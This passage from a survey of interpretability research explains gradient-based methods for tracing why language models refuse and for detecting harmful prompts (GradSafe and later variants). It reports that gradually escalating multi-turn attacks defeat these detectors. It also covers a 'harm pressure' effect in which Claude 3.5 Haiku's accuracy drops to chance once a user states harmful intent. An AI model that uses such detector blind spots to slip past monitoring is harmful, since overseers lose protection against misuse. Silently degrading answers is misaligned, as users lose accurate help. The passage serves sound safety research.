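Their alternative compares a disguised request that the model answers with the plain version that it refuses. After pairing up the tokens of the two versions, it estimates the effect of changing one feature at one token of the disguised request to match the plain one:

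estimated change = (slope along the feature) × (difference between the versions along the feature)

The method differentiates the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions for the two versions. It makes the change that should reduce this divergence most, recomputes all the slopes and repeats. If a feature is equally strong in both versions, the second factor is zero, so the method can select only features that differ between them.

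In Llama-3.1-8B, about six such changes restored the refusal on average. The two earlier methods, adapted to this task, usually failed even after 20. In Gemma-3-27B, the new method needed about nine changes and worked reliably only from layer 36 onwards. In a test on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, token-by-token slopes and recomputation both improved the results. Kumar and Ahuja counted a refusal as restored if the first token matched, and they report cases where this measure was misleading.

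In Llama's early layers, most of the changes were at tokens of the request. By the middle layers, nearly all were at punctuation or chat template tokens, including many at the template tokens after the request. Attention had presumably moved the relevant information there. A large gradient at a comma in a middle layer therefore doesn't mean that the comma made the model refuse.

Even a short list of changes can be hard to interpret. For one disguised request, two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests, and the other weakened one for harmless programming requests. At layer 3, the same request needed five changes, and the last strengthened a feature that is mostly active on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja could not explain why that would lead to a refusal.

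### Detecting harmful requests with GradSafe

A gradient can also be used to classify a request. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, paired each request with the reply "Sure" and computed the gradient of the loss on that reply with respect to the parameters of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They found that, for some parameters, harmful requests produce similar gradients and harmless ones produce different gradients. Their detector works as follows:

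1. Compute the gradients for two harmful and two harmless reference requests, each paired with "Sure". One of the harmless requests asks how to make a cake.

2. Divide every weight matrix into its rows and, separately, its columns. This gives about 2.5 million slices.

3. For each slice, average the two harmful gradients to get a reference. Compute the cosine similarity of all four gradients to this reference, and subtract the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones.

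4. Keep the slices where this gap is above 1. For Llama-2, that is 11.78% of the rows and 3.53% of the columns, or about 200,000 slices.

5. For a new request, compute the gradient on "Sure" and average its cosine similarity to the reference over the chosen slices. A score above 0.25 marks the request as harmful.

Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a gap above 1 requires the harmless gradients to point away from the harmful reference on average. The harmful gradients' similarity to the reference is inflated because the reference is their own average. Even two equally long gradients at right angles would each have a similarity of 0.71 to their average. The selection is therefore less strict than it sounds, and the important test is the one on new requests.

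Xie and colleagues tested on ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts, and XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking, and the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged.

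| Detector | ToxicChat, AUPRC | XSTest, AUPRC | ToxicChat, F1 | XSTest, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0.707 | 0.900 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 | 0.238 | 0.473 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | – | – | 0.604 | 0.921 |
| Llama-2, asked directly | – | – | 0.373 | 0.672 |

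These were strong results for 2024, especially since Llama Guard had been fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples. Choosing the slices helped, as including all parameters lowered the AUPRC on ToxicChat from 0.755 to 0.633.

The method depends on safety training. With the pretrained Llama-2 instead of the chat model, the AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the 0.444 expected by chance. The reply "I'm sorry" worked nearly as well as "Sure", at 0.914, while "I" gave only 0.687.

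GradSafe may partly be detecting that the model was about to refuse. As shown earlier for refusal openings, the gradient at the first token depends on p − e, the model's probabilities minus the target. Suppose the possible openings are "I", "Sure" and "Here", and the model gives them probabilities of (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) for one harmful request and (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) for another. With "Sure" as the target, the two p − e vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.99. For a harmless request with probabilities of (0.02, 0.40, 0.58), the similarity to the first harmful request is 0.54.

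If this is the main reason the method works, a detector could use the probability of a refusal opening instead, which would take much less compute. Xie and colleagues did not include such a detector in their comparison. They also don't give separate results for harmful requests that the model would have answered, where a detector is most useful.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, changed the comparison to ignore the gradients' signs. For each attention head or MLP block, they rescale the gradients, take absolute values and compute two dot products, one with a harmful reference (s_u) and one with a harmless reference (s_s). The component's score is s_u / (s_u + s_s). Averaging these scores over components gave an AUPRC of 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest, slightly better than GradSafe.

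Keeping the signs lowered the result on XSTest to 0.575, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that signs mislead a detector. But their formula needs positive numbers. If s_u is 1 and s_s is −0.9, for example, the score is 10. The drop may show only that this formula doesn't work with signed values.

### Harmful requests spread over a conversation

GradSafe performs much worse on realistic conversations. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) used it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 537 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers over several turns. Their team includes one of GradSafe's developers. They scored the user's messages in groups of up to three and kept the highest score.

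ROC-AUC is the probability that a harmful conversation scores higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic, but only 0.76 when they came from real users. An alarm threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic harmless conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

Some of the fall has other causes. The synthetic conversations were shorter than the harmful ones, while the real ones matched them in length. A manual check found that some of the real "harmless" conversations contained jailbreak templates, so some false alarms may have been justified. Even so, the results on clean test prompts are weak evidence of how the detector would work in practice.

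Results got worse with more context, falling from 0.81 when each message was scored separately to 0.74 when all of them were scored as one text. Sheta and Masoudi suggest that harmless messages dilute the gradient of the harmful one. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, scoring all the messages together worked best, though every setting was close to chance, between 0.55 and 0.59.

They also tested 149 successful automated attacks that began with innocent questions and escalated gradually. Scoring messages one at a time did no better than chance (0.50), and scoring them in groups of three did worse (0.31), which means the grouped scores tended to rate these attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The harmful content mostly appeared in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't see. Such a conversation may contain no single request that would make the model refuse.

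### Tracing an unsafe reply back to the text

Gradients can also rank the words of a conversation. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) tested this on conversations that ended in an unsafe reply. To find out which text mattered, they replaced a user's message or phrase with neutral text and regenerated the model's replies. If an automated judge then rated the conversation as clearly less unsafe, they counted the replaced text as evidence.

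They compared two gradient methods with their own trained model, MTAG-Probe. Gradient × input multiplies each token's embedding (its starting vector) by the slope of the unsafe reply's log-probability. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline where the embeddings of the user's tokens are all zero. The results, in percent, were:

| Method | Ranking of phrases (AUROC) | Ranking of messages (average precision) | Top-ranked message is evidence |
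|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 94.4 | 91.5 | 83.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.3 | 76.0 | 49.5 |
| Gradient × input | 51.7 | 83.1 | 71.6 |

The gradients were almost useless for ranking phrases, where a score of 50 is chance, but they were better at ranking whole messages. The comparison gives MTAG-Probe an advantage because it learned from labels made with the same replacement procedure, while the gradient methods had no training.

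A separate test also supported MTAG-Probe's choices. Deleting the 15% of the user's words that it ranked highest turned 84.3% of unsafe final replies into safe ones, compared with 49.5% for deleting random words. Subramanian and colleagues do not report this test for the gradient methods, although it would have been a fairer comparison because it doesn't use the labels.

### Why nudging and deleting text give different answers

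A small change to a word's embedding barely changes the word, whereas deleting the word can change the meaning of the sentence. In "How do I kill the lights?", the word "lights" makes the request harmless, and a slightly altered "lights" would probably do so just as well. As in the earlier examples of saturation, the gradient can therefore be close to zero even if deleting the word would make the model refuse.

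Integrated gradients is designed to cope with saturation, but in a conversation it gradually moves the embeddings of all the user's words together from a baseline to their actual values. It then divides the total effect among the words, which differs from measuring the effect of removing one phrase and leaving the rest in place. The intermediate embeddings also don't correspond to any word.

The replacement test also lets the model's earlier replies change. Suppose a user's first question leads the model to explain something, and a later request builds on that explanation. Replacing the first question also removes the explanation. The gradient methods keep earlier replies fixed, so they miss any influence the question had through those replies.

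The choice of quantity to differentiate may also matter. Subramanian and colleagues used the average log-probability of the whole unsafe reply, which depends mostly on the reply's topic and wording. Words in the request that help predict the reply's vocabulary could therefore rank above words that led the model to comply. The margin between refusing and complying would be more suitable for studying why a model refuses.

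*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a study of models that reason before they answer, measures each token's effect on a refusal without using gradients. It replaces one token of the request at a time with a neutral mask and measures the change in the model's predictions for the words of its refusal. A request of 100 tokens needs 101 forward passes, which is slower than one backward pass but still practical. Like other tests that remove one part at a time, it can miss tokens with overlapping effects, because masking one leaves the others in place. It also keeps the model's written reasoning fixed, so it doesn't measure any effect a token has by changing that reasoning.

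### Tracing harm through attention

In another approach that doesn't rely on gradients, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (*Circuits Updates*, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question was preceded by a statement that the user intended harm. They call this effect harm pressure.

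Guessing would give 50%, so the model was not consistently choosing the wrong answer. It still seemed to represent the right one internally, since a feature for correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one in 93% of cases. Something was preventing that information from reaching the output.

Goel and colleagues traced the problem to attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and a higher dot product means more attention. If features make up both vectors, the dot product is a sum over pairs of features:

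attention score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of a query feature and a key feature, and qᵢ and kⱼ are the vectors they contribute. Each term is the amount one pair adds to or subtracts from the score. A gradient with respect to aᵢ would combine all the terms that contain aᵢ, so it would show that the feature matters but not which key features it interacts with.

The query feature that stood out is active in texts where the model detects harm and offers an alternative, so the team called it "refuse and redirect". Together with key features for harmful phrases, it reduced attention to the options. Its interaction with the feature for correct answers was negligible. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" brought accuracy back to 93%, so it contributes to the effect.

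The role of the harm features is less clear. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, though strengthening it on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%. The model may use more features and layers to detect harm than to respond to it. Goel and colleagues present the results as preliminary, and some interactions involve parts of the activations that their features don't capture.

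The behaviour Goel and colleagues studied is also not a refusal in the usual sense, because the model gives an answer. But they found similar interactions when the model redirected users who described medical symptoms or asked for help with a fake invoice. The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so the effect arose during later training. The researchers don't know whether that training created the "refuse and redirect" mechanism or extended one that the base model already had.
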